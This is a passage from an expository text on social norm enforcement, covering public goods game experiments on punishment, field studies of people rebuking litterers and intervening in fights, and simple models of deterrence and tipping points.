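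Students punished free riders to a fairly similar extent in every city, but cities differed in antisocial punishment, which is punishment of people who contributed as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in some cities, but in others players punished generous contributors as harshly as free riders. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). A free rider has little reason to contribute more if doing so will also attract punishment.

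Revenge explains part of this antisocial punishment. Players who had received more punishment in one round gave out more antisocial punishment in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Another motive is a spiteful wish to get ahead of others. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, found that defectors punished cooperators a good deal, but stopped when punishing could no longer change the earnings gap between them. Cooperators then spent even more on punishing defectors. So cooperators appear to punish because they think someone has behaved badly, and defectors to get ahead.

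"Antisocial" punishment includes some milder cases, such as punishing someone who contributed the same amount as the punisher. Herrmann and colleagues also allow that some punishers may have wanted to push already decent contributors to give more.

It is also unclear whether antisocial punishment causes low cooperation. In cities with more antisocial punishment, players contributed less even in the first round, before anyone had experienced punishment. They may have foreseen how others would behave, or something else about these groups may have produced both results. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports a 2024 experiment that varied the share of cooperators directly. Antisocial punishment increased when there were more cooperators, so low cooperation probably does not cause it. More likely, antisocial punishment reduces cooperation.

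Herrmann and colleagues also found less antisocial punishment in countries where the rule of law was stronger and where people more strongly condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. They infer that informal punishment works better where formal institutions also work well, and see the harm done by revenge as one reason modern societies hand punishment to the state. If they are right, ordinary people's willingness to object is a poor replacement for a failing police force or court. However, the comparison covers only 16 groups of students, and countries with strong legal institutions differ from others in many other ways.

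### Changing 14 features at once

By 2026, more than 2,500 papers had studied punishment in public goods games. Most varied only one or two features of the game, which made their results hard to combine. If punishment raises earnings in one laboratory's long game but not in another's short one, the cause could be the game's length, the group size, the cost of punishing or something neither team reported.

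*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in April 2026) varied 14 features of the game together. Groups had between 2 and 20 players and played between 1 and 30 rounds. Some could chat, some could see one another's earnings, and some could pay to reward each other. The study also varied how much a contribution returned, how much it cost to punish, and how much the punished player lost. The 7,100 participants, recruited online, made 147,618 decisions under 360 conditions. The researchers tested each combination of features in a pair of games that differed by design only in whether players could punish.

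To compare such different games, Alsobay and colleagues used a measure called normalised efficiency:

(group's earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) ÷ (earnings if everybody contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes).

In the standard four-player game, the group earns 80 tokens in a round if nobody contributes and 128 if everyone contributes everything. Earning 80 scores 0 and earning 128 scores 1, so a group that earns 104 scores 0.5. Heavy punishment can push the score below 0, and rewards can raise it above 1.

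If players neither punish nor reward, the score is simply the share of their tokens that they contribute. That makes the study's averages easier to read. In the first wave, contributions rose from 73% to 80% of the endowment when players could punish, but efficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.63. Contributions of 80% would have given a score of about 0.8 if nobody had punished, so punishment destroyed something like a sixth of everything the groups could have gained by cooperating. (This is only approximate, because some groups could also give rewards.)

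The first wave covered 320 conditions but ran each only once. For the second wave, the researchers drew 20 new pairs of conditions at random, registered them and the sample sizes in advance, and ran each condition 8 to 12 times.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, without and with punishment | 73%, 80% | 74%, 82% |
| Average efficiency, without and with | 0.71, 0.63 | 0.72, 0.68 |
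| Where punishment did most harm | 0.78, 0.44 | 0.72, 0.40 |
| Where punishment did most good | 0.56, 0.80 | 0.63, 0.81 |

The rise in contributions held up well in the second wave. The average loss of efficiency was smaller, and its confidence interval just included zero. It is therefore safer to say that punishment brought no average gain than that it usually does harm.

The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the first wave, it ranged from a 44% loss of efficiency to a 43% gain, but Alsobay and colleagues had to group similar conditions into 20 clusters to calculate these figures. In the second wave, which measured each setting more precisely, it ranged from a 44% loss to a 29% gain. Even there, they attribute only 37% of the variation between settings to real differences, and the rest to chance. The most extreme of 20 noisy results are usually more extreme than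 the true effects, so the true range is probably narrower. Still, the differences were larger than chance alone would readily produce.

### Why talking matters

Alsobay and colleagues next used the first wave to build a statistical model that predicts how groups with punishment will fare. The model uses the 14 features and the result of the matching game without punishment, and it allows for interactions between pairs of features. In the 20 new settings, its predictions accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes. The average forecast of 500 laypeople accounted for 5%, and that of 53 experts for 2%. No individual forecaster did better than the model. However, only six of the experts had been approached because they had published on public goods games, and 20 settings are too few to be sure how large the model's advantage is.

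To find out which features mattered, the researchers scrambled them one at a time and measured how much the prediction error increased. Scrambling whether players could chat increased the error by 60%. The next largest increase, 18%, came from scrambling whether tokens started in a player's own account or in the shared fund. Scrambling the number of rounds increased the error by 11.5%, and scrambling whether rewards were available increased it by 4.6%.

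Groups that could chat did better with punishment almost regardless of the other features. The experiment did not test why, but Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players can use a chat to agree on what everyone should contribute and what will happen to those who don't. They can also coordinate, so that they don't all punish one free rider while another goes unpunished. In the stealing games described earlier, victims could tell whose job it was to punish because punishing cost some of them less than others. In a chat, people can settle this in words. Chatting may also make arbitrary punishment and retaliation less likely, since people who know the rule can more easily see a penalty as deserved.

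Talking helps groups cooperate even when they can't punish, and some of that benefit may have been included in the estimate of how much talking helps punishment. The model adjusts for how each group's counterpart did without punishment, but in the first wave this was a rough measure because it came from a single game.

Time alone may not be enough to make punishment worthwhile. In the same study, more rounds made punishment more effective only when players could chat, and less so if they could see one another's earnings. Yet in the earlier long experiments, punishment became worthwhile without any discussion. Those experiments used groups of four and fairly powerful punishments, while the model describes a pattern across many kinds of game, so both results could be right.

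More surprisingly, how much the target lost for each coin the punisher spent made almost no difference to the predictions. Alsobay and colleagues think the setting may matter more, but also that their model may have missed a real effect. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, a 2025 paper on experiments with successive "generations" of players, gives some reason to suspect a missed effect. Contributions stayed high when punishing cost 1 cent, but fell to a fairly low level after nine generations when it cost 5.

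### Which people, and which norms

Almaatouq, one of the researchers behind the 14-feature study, warned in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) that these games differ greatly from real situations such as vaccination or recycling. On this view, policymakers who want to know how a measure will work in their own setting should run a similar experiment there.

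Even people from the same area can react differently to peer punishment. *Norms of Punishment* (Bortolotti, Casari and Pancotto, 2014) compared students with members of the general population who shared their geographical and cultural background. The students cooperated less than the others without punishment but more with it, because punishment raised cooperation only among the students. Since so much of the evidence comes from students, it may overstate how well peer punishment works on everyone else.

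Peer punishment can also enforce harmful norms. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a version of the game in which contributions made the group poorer, so everyone would have done best by keeping their money. Players who could punish contributed an average of 5.6 units per round, against 1.6 for those who could not. In a second variant, the figures were 3.4 and 0.7. As in the ordinary game, high contributors did most of the punishing and low contributors received most of it. Peer punishment fairly dependably changes what people do, at least among the students and online volunteers who usually play these games, but higher contributions do not show that the group is better off.

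## How people enforce norms in everyday life

Players in the laboratory punish by typing a number, and in most games the target never learns who did it, whereas a passenger who wants a stranger to pick up a dropped coffee cup has to ask face to face. *Norm enforcement in the city* (Balafoutas and Nikiforakis, 2012) compared the two situations in Athens. Of the students there who had played the public goods game for Herrmann and colleagues, 88.6% paid to punish somebody. When experimenters broke a norm in front of passengers in the city's main subway station, only 11.7% of the passengers enforced it.

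The gap is smaller than it looks, because the students had ten chances to punish and the passengers had one. Someone with an 11.7% chance of punishing in each round would have about a 71% chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds. Even so, most passengers said nothing, and later experiments in other cities had similar results.

### Rebukes between strangers

Balafoutas and Nikiforakis staged 300 norm violations in spring 2011. In half of them, an experimenter dropped a piece of paper or a plastic bottle in a corridor while a passenger walked up behind. In the other half, the experimenter stood on the left side of an escalator, where people walk, and blocked the passenger behind for about eight seconds. The experimenter ignored the first request to move, and only passengers who insisted counted as enforcers.

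Passengers enforced the escalator rule in 29 of 150 cases but objected to littering in only 6 of 150. Yet in a survey at the station, 91% of respondents said that littering would bother them "quite a lot" or "a lot", against 45% for blocking the escalator. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis suggest that because everybody knows not to litter, passengers infer that someone who does it openly probably doesn't care what others think and may react aggressively, whereas someone standing on the wrong side of an escalator may just not know the rule. Among respondents who would be bothered but wouldn't object, 72% feared retaliation from the litterer and 45% from the person on the escalator. The offender's physical size did not seem to matter, as passengers confronted men 1.90 metres tall about as often as men 1.70 metres tall.

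People may not punish a worse offence more if it makes the offender seem more dangerous. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) tested this at the two largest train stations in Cologne. Actresses littered 404 times, each time near a passenger standing alone. They dropped either an empty coffee cup or a large paper bag of rubbish that included the same cup. People surveyed at the stations considered the bag worse and thought it deserved a stronger reprimand. But passengers rebuked the litterer in 14.9% of cases when she dropped a cup and 14.4% when she dropped a bag.

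In the survey, 53.7% of those who would be bothered by the cup but stay silent said they feared retaliation, compared with 67% for the bag. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the people surveyed were not the passengers in the experiment, so fear is a likely but unproven explanation. A bag of rubbish is only somewhat worse than a cup, so the experiment shows that rebukes did not keep pace with a modest increase in severity, but it provides little evidence about really serious offences.

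Passengers could also punish littering by withholding help. In half of the cases, the actress dropped some books 10 to 15 seconds after littering. Passengers helped her in 13% of cases when she had dropped a cup and 12% when she had dropped a bag. In an earlier experiment at the same stations, 43% had helped someone who had done nothing wrong, so roughly 30% of passengers seem to have withheld help they would otherwise have given. When the books fell, 9% rebuked her, compared with 20% when no books fell. Balafoutas and colleagues conclude that people withhold help instead of rebuking when they can, though the falling books may also have interrupted a few passengers who were about to speak. A woman who gets no help might not realize that her littering was the reason.

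In that earlier experiment, reported in *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field*, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2014) also tested whether onlookers reward people who speak up. One actor littered, and a second told the litterer off and then dropped some books. Passengers were no more likely to help the second actor than someone who had not rebuked anybody. According to NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment*, passengers were also nearly five times as likely to rebuke a woman for littering as to rebuke a man. All the litterers in the later experiment were women, so its figures may overstate how often people in Cologne rebuke men. In Athens, the offender's sex made no difference.

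### Surroundings, noise and queues

Berger and Hevenstone (2016), in *Norm enforcement in the city revisited*, repeated the Athens littering test in Bern, Zurich and New York. An experimenter threw an empty bottle on the ground near a rubbish bin as a crowd got off a tram or subway train. Fradera (2016), in *Researchers chucked litter on the streets of New York and Bern*, reports that someone directly challenged the litterer in 10% of the Swiss cases and 4% of those in New York. In another quarter of the Swiss cases people shook their heads or muttered, and in 13% they picked up the bottle themselves, which dealt with the litter but did not penalise the litterer.

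When the experimenters had put bags of rubbish around the bin, people challenged the litterer in less than 3% of cases, compared with nearly 8% when the area was clean. They picked up the bottle in just over 1% of cases, compared with 16%. So people do less to uphold the norm where others have visibly broken it.

People react more strongly to noise. In *The Sanctioning Dilemma*, Przepiorka and Berger (2016) had someone play music aloud on a phone in an open-plan train car, and passengers objected in 45 of 90 cases. They were more likely to object when the car was fuller. Passengers who stood to gain more from silence were also more likely to object, as the volunteer's dilemma predicts when people differ in what they gain or lose by objecting.

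| Place | Violation | Cases with a direct objection |
|---|---|---|
| Athens subway | Littering | 4% |
| Athens subway | Blocking an escalator | 19% |
| Cologne stations | Dropping a cup | 15% |
| Cologne stations | Dropping a bag of rubbish | 14% |
| Swiss transit stops | Littering | 10% |
| New York subway | Littering | 4% |
| Train car | Playing music aloud | 50% |

These rates are not fully comparable, because the Athens experimenters required people on the escalator to insist, and some tests had one witness while others had a crowd. Still, the two highest rates are for violations that inconvenienced the witnesses and that they could end by objecting, whereas rebuking someone who has already dropped a cup spares the witness no inconvenience.

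Jumping a queue also harms the people who see it, but they don't always object. Nikiforakis, who grew up in Greece, recalled drivers cutting in front of long lines of cars waiting to turn, "And nobody would say anything, except maybe for me." People may stay silent partly because they don't know whether others would support them. *Risk, sanctions and norm change* reports a survey on social distancing that asked how people would react to someone standing less than a metre away in a line. Respondents were about 5 percentage points more willing to object if told that most people would do so, and 7 points more willing if told that most people approved of objecting. The situation was imagined, and people may be less willing to object in a real one. In Athens, 19% of respondents said they would confront a litterer, but only 4% of passengers in stations did.

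### Gossip, confrontation and avoidance

Gossip has little effect among strangers on a platform, because nobody knows the litterer's name, but it can work among friends, relatives and colleagues. Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, sent 257 people in the Netherlands a survey every evening for two weeks. It asked participants whether anyone had done something they thought was wrong, to them or to someone else, and how they had responded. The participants reported about 1,500 violations (the paper gives both 1,507 and 1,468).

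Participants told someone else about the behaviour in 44% of cases, confronted the offender in 35%, and avoided the offender in 35%, sometimes doing more than one of these. When they had been present, they were about as likely to confront the offender (43%) as to gossip (46%), so gossip was more common overall partly because people often hear about bad behaviour only afterwards.

These rates of confrontation are much higher than those for littering. One reason is that many of the offences had harmed the participants themselves, and being the victim nearly tripled the odds of confronting the offender. Victims and observers felt similarly strong urges to punish, but victims were more likely to act on them. Participants were also more likely to confront people whose welfare they valued, and less likely to gossip about or avoid them. Molho and colleagues measured how much participants valued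 an offender's welfare by asking how much money they would give up so that the offender could receive €10. Correcting a close friend or partner can bring years of better treatment, and people can roughly predict how someone they know will react.

People with more power over the situation were also more likely to confront the offender. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they or the offender had had more influence over what happened. Each extra point in their own favour went with about 60% higher odds of confrontation, which would turn a 35% chance into one of about 47%. People with less influence gossiped about and avoided the offender more. This is consistent with a fear of retaliation, but people who confront an offender and get results will also feel more influential afterwards, so confrontation may partly explain the higher ratings.

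The more morally wrong participants found an act, the more likely they were to gossip about the offender or avoid them, and the less likely they were to confront them. Each extra point of wrongness, out of five, raised the odds of gossip by about 25% and lowered the odds of confrontation by about 14%. Anger was associated with more punishment of every kind, while disgust was associated mainly with gossip and avoidance.

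The diary study's estimate of how much people punish is probably too high. Asking participants every evening may have made them notice and respond to more offences. "Gossip" included telling anyone, so complaining to a partner counted even if the offender never suffered for it.

### Why somebody usually steps into a fight

Bystanders seem much braver in camera footage. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied recordings of 219 public conflicts, from heated arguments to serious violence, in the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts. The rate did not differ significantly between the cities, although people feel much less safe in Cape Town.

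Much of the contrast with littering comes from counting groups instead of individuals. The conflicts had an average of 16.3 bystanders, of whom 3.8 intervened, or less than a quarter. If each of 16 people had an independent 15% chance of acting, about the rate for passengers in Cologne, at least one would act 93% of the time. This is only a rough comparison because real bystanders influence one another. The odds that someone would intervene rose by about 10% with each additional bystander.

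Philpot and colleagues counted bystanders as intervening if they made calming gestures, blocked or pulled away an aggressor, comforted a victim or helped the injured. Someone who separates two drunk men is trying to prevent an injury and may not want to punish either of them. The recordings had no sound, so a verbal rebuke didn't count. The conflicts lasted more than three minutes on average, which gave people time to react. Everyone except the two original opponents counted as a bystander, including any friends present.

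Earlier studies found lower rates of intervention. One based on police files found attempts at mediation in 11% of disputes, another found intervention in 74%, and observers in bars recorded rates between 26% and 40%. Philpot and colleagues argue that police files omit much of what happens in a chaotic fight and that observers miss much of it. Their own sample came mostly from nightlife districts, where alcohol may have made people bolder.

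Fear deters people less in these situations than the littering studies would suggest. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* reviews later camera research, which found that the level of danger did not affect whether bystanders intervened, and that those who did were unlikely to become victims themselves. Seeing a victim who needs immediate help evidently gives people a reason to act that they lack when the problem is a cup on a platform.

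### Guala's objection

If few people rebuke strangers, perhaps norms do not depend on the costly punishment seen in experiments. Guala argued this in *Reciprocity* (2012). He accepts that people in laboratories will pay to punish free riders, but he disputes that such punishment sustains cooperation elsewhere, and in particular that it did so in small societies without police or courts.

His evidence comes mainly from anthropology. Polly Wiessner recorded 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi, a foraging people of southern Africa. Only 8% had bad consequences for the punisher, and none of those episodes concerned sharing or economic free riding. Physical confrontation occurred in 2%. The Hadza of Tanzania told another anthropologist that they usually move away when someone in the camp is lazy or stingy. Violent punishment in such societies is mostly over sexual jealousy, and it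 tends to break groups apart.

Guala thinks people enforce norms with sanctions that burden the punisher less. Such a sanction may benefit the punisher more than it burdens them, or all members of the group may share the burden equally, so that the punisher ends up no worse off than anyone else. Gossip takes little effort and is something people do anyway. Ostracism spreads the loss of a member across the whole group.

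He illustrates this with Colin Turnbull's account of Cephu, a Mbuti hunter in central Africa. The Mbuti hunted by stretching their nets in a long arc while others drove animals towards them. Cephu secretly set up his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal. On the way back to camp, the others criticised him behind his back, and young men mocked him. At a meeting, he said he deserved a better position because he was a chief, and another headman calmly suggested that he leave if he was too important to hunt with them. Cephu knew that his few families could not hunt alone, so he apologised, and the others took all his meat. Later somebody brought his family food. The penalty was severe for a while, but nobody had to confront him alone, and the group ate the meat.

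Other research broadly supports Guala on lone punishers. *Cross-societal variation in norm enforcement systems* (Molho, De Petrillo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 comparisons between societies. Some people everywhere thought some offences deserved punishment, but case studies describe several societies where uninvolved people rarely or never punish offenders. Students in eight countries also considered punishment by a group more appropriate than punishment by an individual.

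Balafoutas and Nikiforakis answer that members of small societies meet repeatedly and have many ways to punish, so the rarity of costly punishment there doesn't show that people are unwilling to punish strangers. Their own experiment shows that a minority are willing. Punishment may also be rare because the threat of it works, as in the long laboratory games where players seldom needed to punish. Gossip is limited too, because it can damage only someone with a reputation to lose among the people who will hear it. It could easily hurt Cephu but would hardly affect a litterer in a subway station.

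### Serious offences and powerful offenders

Guala also cites research on the Chaldean community in Detroit, whose members openly criticise one another over small matters such as recycling but deal with serious ones through gossip. In the Dutch diaries, people were also a little less likely to confront an offender over a serious wrong than a minor one, and much less likely to confront someone more powerful than themselves.

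Violence in public is an important exception, but stepping in is harder when the offender has authority. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* examines a case in which the offender was a police officer. Bystanders pleaded with the officers and filmed them but did not stop the killing, and they would normally have called the police for help. Bystanders who act as a group may have a better chance against a powerful person. Cephu's claim to be a chief did not help him once the whole band had turned on him, and in some small societies coalitions occasionally killed leaders who had become bullies.

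Forming a coalition takes time, and gossip is a slow way to start one. Suppose a factory manager is falsifying safety records. An employee who would readily tell a colleague to put on a helmet may tell only her husband about the records and start looking for another job. The manager can take her silence for consent, and her co-workers keep using the machines unless the story reaches someone who can act on it.

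## How a norm collapses when too few people enforce it

When an employee keeps quiet about a manager who falsifies safety records, other managers learn that they can falsify records fairly safely. If more of them do it, the few people still willing to object have more cases to deal with, and each offender runs less risk. When offences are rare, by contrast, each one gets everyone's full attention, so they stay rare. Two towns with the same rules, the same penalties and the same sort of people can therefore settle at very different levels of compliance.

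### Three resting points

Suppose 100 people decide each day whether to break a rule. One would gain about 1 by breaking it, another about 2, and so on up to about 100. A sanction takes 100 from the violator. Another 20 people enforce the rule, and each can sanction one violator a day.

Let V be the number of violators on a given day. If V is 20 or less, every violator receives a sanction, which outweighs anything they could have gained, so nobody breaks the rule the next day. If V is more than 20, each violator has a 20/V chance of a sanction and an expected loss of 100 × 20/V. People break the rule if they would gain more than that. Because gains are spread evenly, 100 − x people would gain more than any given amount x. If people judge the risk by what happened the day before, the next day's number of violators is therefore

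100 − 100 × 20/V = 100(1 − 20/V).

The number of rule-breakers, V, stays the same from day to day when V = 100(1 − 20/V). Multiplying by V gives V² − 100V + 2,000 = 0, so V = 50 ± √500, which is about 28 or 72. The number also stays at zero once it gets there, because anyone who breaks the rule alone is certain to be caught.

The number of violators is stable only at zero and 72, and the tipping point between them is about 28. If 30 people break the rule one day, 33 do so the next, then 40, 50, 60, 67 and 70, and the number levels off at 72. If 25 people break it, 20 do so the next day and nobody the day after. At 72 violators, the expected loss is about 28, and the 72 people who would gain more than that keep breaking the rule.

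With E enforcers, the solutions are V = 50 ± √(2,500 − 100E). The table gives rounded results.

| Enforcers | Tipping point | Stable high number of violators |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 95 |
| 10 | 11 | 89 |
| 20 | 28 | 72 |
| 24 | 40 | 60 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 |
| More than 25 | none | none |

At 25 enforcers the two solutions meet, and above 25 only full compliance survives.

As in Axelrod's games, enforcement can weaken unnoticed while everyone complies. Suppose the number of enforcers falls from 50 to 10. With 50, any outbreak of violations dies out, but with 10, a single day with 12 violators starts a rise to 89 violators. People who have not had to object for years may also be out of practice, so a town may have fewer effective enforcers than its residents think.

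### Why a short burst of enforcement can last

Suppose the town has 72 violators and ten extra enforcers join the usual 20. The number of violators falls to 59 the next day, then to 49, 38 and 22 over the next three days. The extra ten can now leave, because 22 is below the tipping point for 20 enforcers, and two days later nobody breaks the rule. If the extra enforcers leave a day earlier, when there are 38 violators, the number climbs back to 72.

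A larger burst works faster. With 60 enforcers for a single day, the number of violators drops from 72 to 17, which the usual 20 enforcers can handle. Both bursts take 40 extra days of enforcers' work, but the larger one leads to 77 sanctions in total, compared with 149 for the smaller one. Without a burst, the town issues 20 sanctions a day indefinitely, so after eight days it has issued more than it would have with either burst.

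The public policy scholar Mark Kleiman applied this reasoning to crime. The main example in *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005) is a group of 1,000 commuters who can pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket by using a shoppers' car park. One ticket-writer can issue 100 tickets a day. If all 1,000 park illegally, each can expect to lose only $3, so nobody has a reason to pay $10. Kleiman called this problem "enforcement swamping". If nearly everyone parks legally, anyone who parks illegally is sure to get a ticket. The tipping point is 300 illegal parkers, where the expected loss is exactly $10.

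Three more ticket-writers would raise the expected loss to $12. As some commuters gave up parking there, the risk to the rest would increase, and eventually the three could move on to another car park. Kleiman also suggested keeping only the original ticket-writer and having them start at the front every day. The 100 drivers parked nearest the front would be certain of a ticket and would learn to park elsewhere. Each space they left empty would bring another car within the ticket-writer's reach, until the whole car park was covered. A sign announcing the plan beforehand would speed this up.

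Kleiman later developed the idea with Beau Kilmer and explained their model in a blog post, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009). Al and Bob each save $10 by breaking a rule that carries a $15 penalty, but the authorities can punish only one of them per round. If both break it, each faces an expected penalty of $7.50, which is less than the $10 he saves, so both break it. If the authorities announce that they will punish Al first if he breaks the rule, Al will comply. Bob would then be certain to be punished if he broke it, so he complies too, and nobody is punished. In the town with 20 enforcers, punishing violators in alphabetical order would have the same effect. But this requires enforcers to follow a common plan, and bystanders who object when they feel like it usually don't have one.

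### What the deterrence model assumes

Kleiman and Kilmer's simplest cases and the worked example assume that enforcers have a fixed capacity, and that people know the risk, weigh it calmly against the gain, and have no scruples about breaking the rule.

Enforcement is much easier when some people have scruples. If 30 of the 100 people would never break the rule, the equation becomes V = 70(1 − 20/V), which has no solution. The same 20 enforcers who were stuck with 72 violators before can now bring the number down to zero. There are 30 fewer possible violators, and enforcers can concentrate on the other 70.

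Kleiman thought real offenders were less rational than this, and described many of them as reckless, impulsive and ill-informed. He inferred that punishment should be swift and predictable, since a small chance of a severe sentence years later would have little effect on them. But Tyler (2025) reviews research on how people perceive the risk of punishment and argues that other approaches are at least as powerful as deterrence and cost less.

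A burst of enforcement may also come too late to change some people's behaviour. *Dynamics of Deterrence* (2026), an economic study of punishment policy in the United States, finds that people's earlier choices about crime and work have lasting consequences that make them less responsive to changes in policy. For example, someone with a criminal record and no work history will find it harder to switch to legal work.

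Kleiman's blog post cites HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii that responded to each violation with a swift, short spell in jail, as a sign that the principle works in practice. *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore et al., 2016) reports a test of the approach at four other US sites, where overall it did no better than ordinary probation. This suggests that the behavioural assumptions fit parking better than drug use or violent crime, though it doesn't refute the arithmetic of swamping.

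Enforcers can also miss their chance by waiting. Jehiel and Leduc (2026), in *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests*, model a government deciding when to repress a growing protest. Whether the crowd is looting shops or demanding an election, the threat of punishment stops deterring people once the crowd is large enough. The government has to act before then, but it has an incentive to delay while the threat still works. If protesters cannot see exactly how many others have joined, the government may wait even longer to keep them guessing, and the protest can grow too large for punishment to deter anyone.

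### Enforcers who take their cue from others

So far we have assumed that the number of enforcers stays fixed as violations rise. In practice, people often decide whether to object by looking at what others do. People in Bern, Zurich and New York, for instance, were less likely to challenge someone for littering when there was already rubbish around.

In *Conditional punishment*, Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2020) measured how people's willingness to punish depends on what others do. They paired 999 participants at random for a single game. If both players cooperated, each earned 18 points, and if both defected, each earned 16. If only one defected, the defector earned 25 and the other earned 9. Players could then give up to 10 of their points to punish a partner who had defected, and each point they gave up took 3 from the partner. Before deciding, they said how much they would punish in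 a range of situations. For half of the participants, the situations differed in how many people in an earlier group had cooperated, and for the rest, in how heavily that group had punished. The earlier group could not affect anyone's earnings.

Between 55% and 64% of participants punished in at least one situation, and many of them based how much they punished on what an earlier group had done. Those who punished more when cooperation was common gave an average of 1.6 punishment points if almost nobody in the earlier group had cooperated and 6.3 if almost everybody had. Those who punished more when others had done so gave 0.8 points if the earlier group had not punished at all and 6.5 if it had punished as heavily as possible. Others punished by the same amount whatever the earlier group had done.

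Li and colleagues then built these types into a model of a whole population. In its simplest version, people cooperate if they believe that more than half of the others would punish a defector. Conditional punishers act only if they believe that more than half of the others cooperate, or that more than half punish. If people seldom make mistakes and can observe everyone, cooperation prevails in the long run when

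(share who always punish) + ½ × (share who punish conditionally) > ½.

About 40% of participants in the experiment never punished. If the same is true of a population, more than 40% would have to punish unconditionally for cooperation to last, leaving less than 20% who wait to see what others do. These figures show that one person who punishes unconditionally does as much to sustain cooperation as two who wait. They are not a forecast, because the model's thresholds of one half are only illustrative.

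The town with 100 potential violators shows how a norm might collapse. Suppose it has 30 enforcers, which is enough to guarantee compliance if they all keep enforcing the rule, but one of them stops for every five people who break it. With V violators, the number of active enforcers is then 30 − V/5, and the town has a tipping point at about 35 violators and a stable high level of violations at about 85. At that level only 13 enforcers are still active. The other 17 have not changed their minds about the rule and might well start objecting again if violations fell.

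In Li and colleagues' simulations, people who copy other punishers help cooperation get started, while those who punish when cooperation is common help keep it high. The second group does little to rebuild a norm because they punish only after compliance has recovered.

### Misreading what others think

People can misjudge one another's views of a norm, as the Oregon landlords did. If most people still disapprove of a practice but think their neighbours have stopped caring, they may keep quiet, and each person's silence then seems to confirm the others' belief.

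Mistaken beliefs can also preserve a norm. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that the vast majority of young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, these men became more willing to help their wives look for work. Months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

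Such errors make change hard to predict. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that people may share good reasons to abandon a norm and still not act together, because those who move first often suffer for it. In the worked example, too, people who test a well-enforced rule one at a time will each be caught. Kleiman remarked that his law-abiding commuters could overwhelm the single ticket-writer by all parking illegally on the same day, but that they would need a meeting or a conspiracy to arrange it.

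A public event can weaken a norm by changing what people expect others to disapprove of. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, asked people in strongly Republican states whether they would authorise a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. Participants agreed less often if they had not been assured of anonymity, presumably because they expected others to disapprove. The gap disappeared among those who had first learned that Donald Trump was virtually certain to win their state. After Trump won the election, the gap was gone even among participants who had not been given that information.

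More people were willing to support the donation openly, but private support did not rise to match. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin also found that people judged someone who had publicly expressed a xenophobic view less harshly if the view was popular where that person lived. So those who spoke up were partly right to expect milder sanctions. An election result also reaches everyone at once, and everyone knows that others have seen it. If it prompts 30 people in the town with 20 enforcers to break a rule on the same day, they are past the tipping point, even though none of them would have dared to break it alone.

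### Experiments on tipping

Tipping points are hard to locate in real societies because nobody can rerun history with a slightly smaller minority. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes an online experiment that comes close to this, with 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired players at random, showed them a picture of a face and asked them to name it. Players gained 10 cents if they typed the same name as their partner and lost 10 cents otherwise. They saw only what they and their partner had typed, but every group soon agreed on a name.

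The researchers' confederates in each group then began typing a different name and kept to it until the end. The other players could not tell who the confederates were. In five groups, confederates made up at most 21% of the players, and the new name never caught on. On average, only 6% of the other players were using it by the final round. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31% of the players, and most of the others switched every time. In one pair of groups, the attempt failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

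The result came close to the prediction of a simple model in which people use whichever name they have seen most often in their last 12 encounters. In large simulated populations, the majority switches to the new name once the minority reaches about 24%. Centola and colleagues found that this threshold depends heavily on how much people remember and which name they prefer. The minority has to reach about 40% if people remember 100 encounters, but less than 10% is enough if they like the new name twice as much as the old one. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal threshold, though it is often quoted as one.

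Choosing a name for a face also differs from following a moral rule. Players had no reason to care which name won, and nobody could choose to punish those who used the other one. The confederates never gave in, whereas real campaigners lose money, friends and patience. Either name works equally well once everyone uses it, but people who gain by polluting or cheating still gain when everyone else has stopped. The experiment shows how a committed minority can replace one way of coordinating with another, but it provides much less evidence about how many enforcers it takes to stop people from breaking a rule when they would gain by it.

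In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) had players choose between two options and rewarded them for choosing the same one as other people. Each player also earned more from coordinating on one option than on the other, and over time more players came to prefer the option that was not the norm. A player who switched early got the preferred option but paid a penalty for not matching the others. In *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler explain that in a threshold model of this kind, people's willingness to depart from a norm depends on how many others have already done so.

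A simplified version shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose choosing the new option brings a person an extra benefit d, and failing to match a randomly chosen partner costs L. If a share s of the others have switched, switching pays when d − L(1 − s) is greater than −Ls, which means

s > ½ − d/(2L).

With d = 3 and L = 6, a person will switch once 25% of the others have. Raising L, the penalty for standing out, to 10 raises that threshold to 35%, and raising it to 30 raises the threshold to 45%. The harsher the penalty, the closer the share of switchers must get to a majority before the rest will follow, even if everyone would be better off with the new option.

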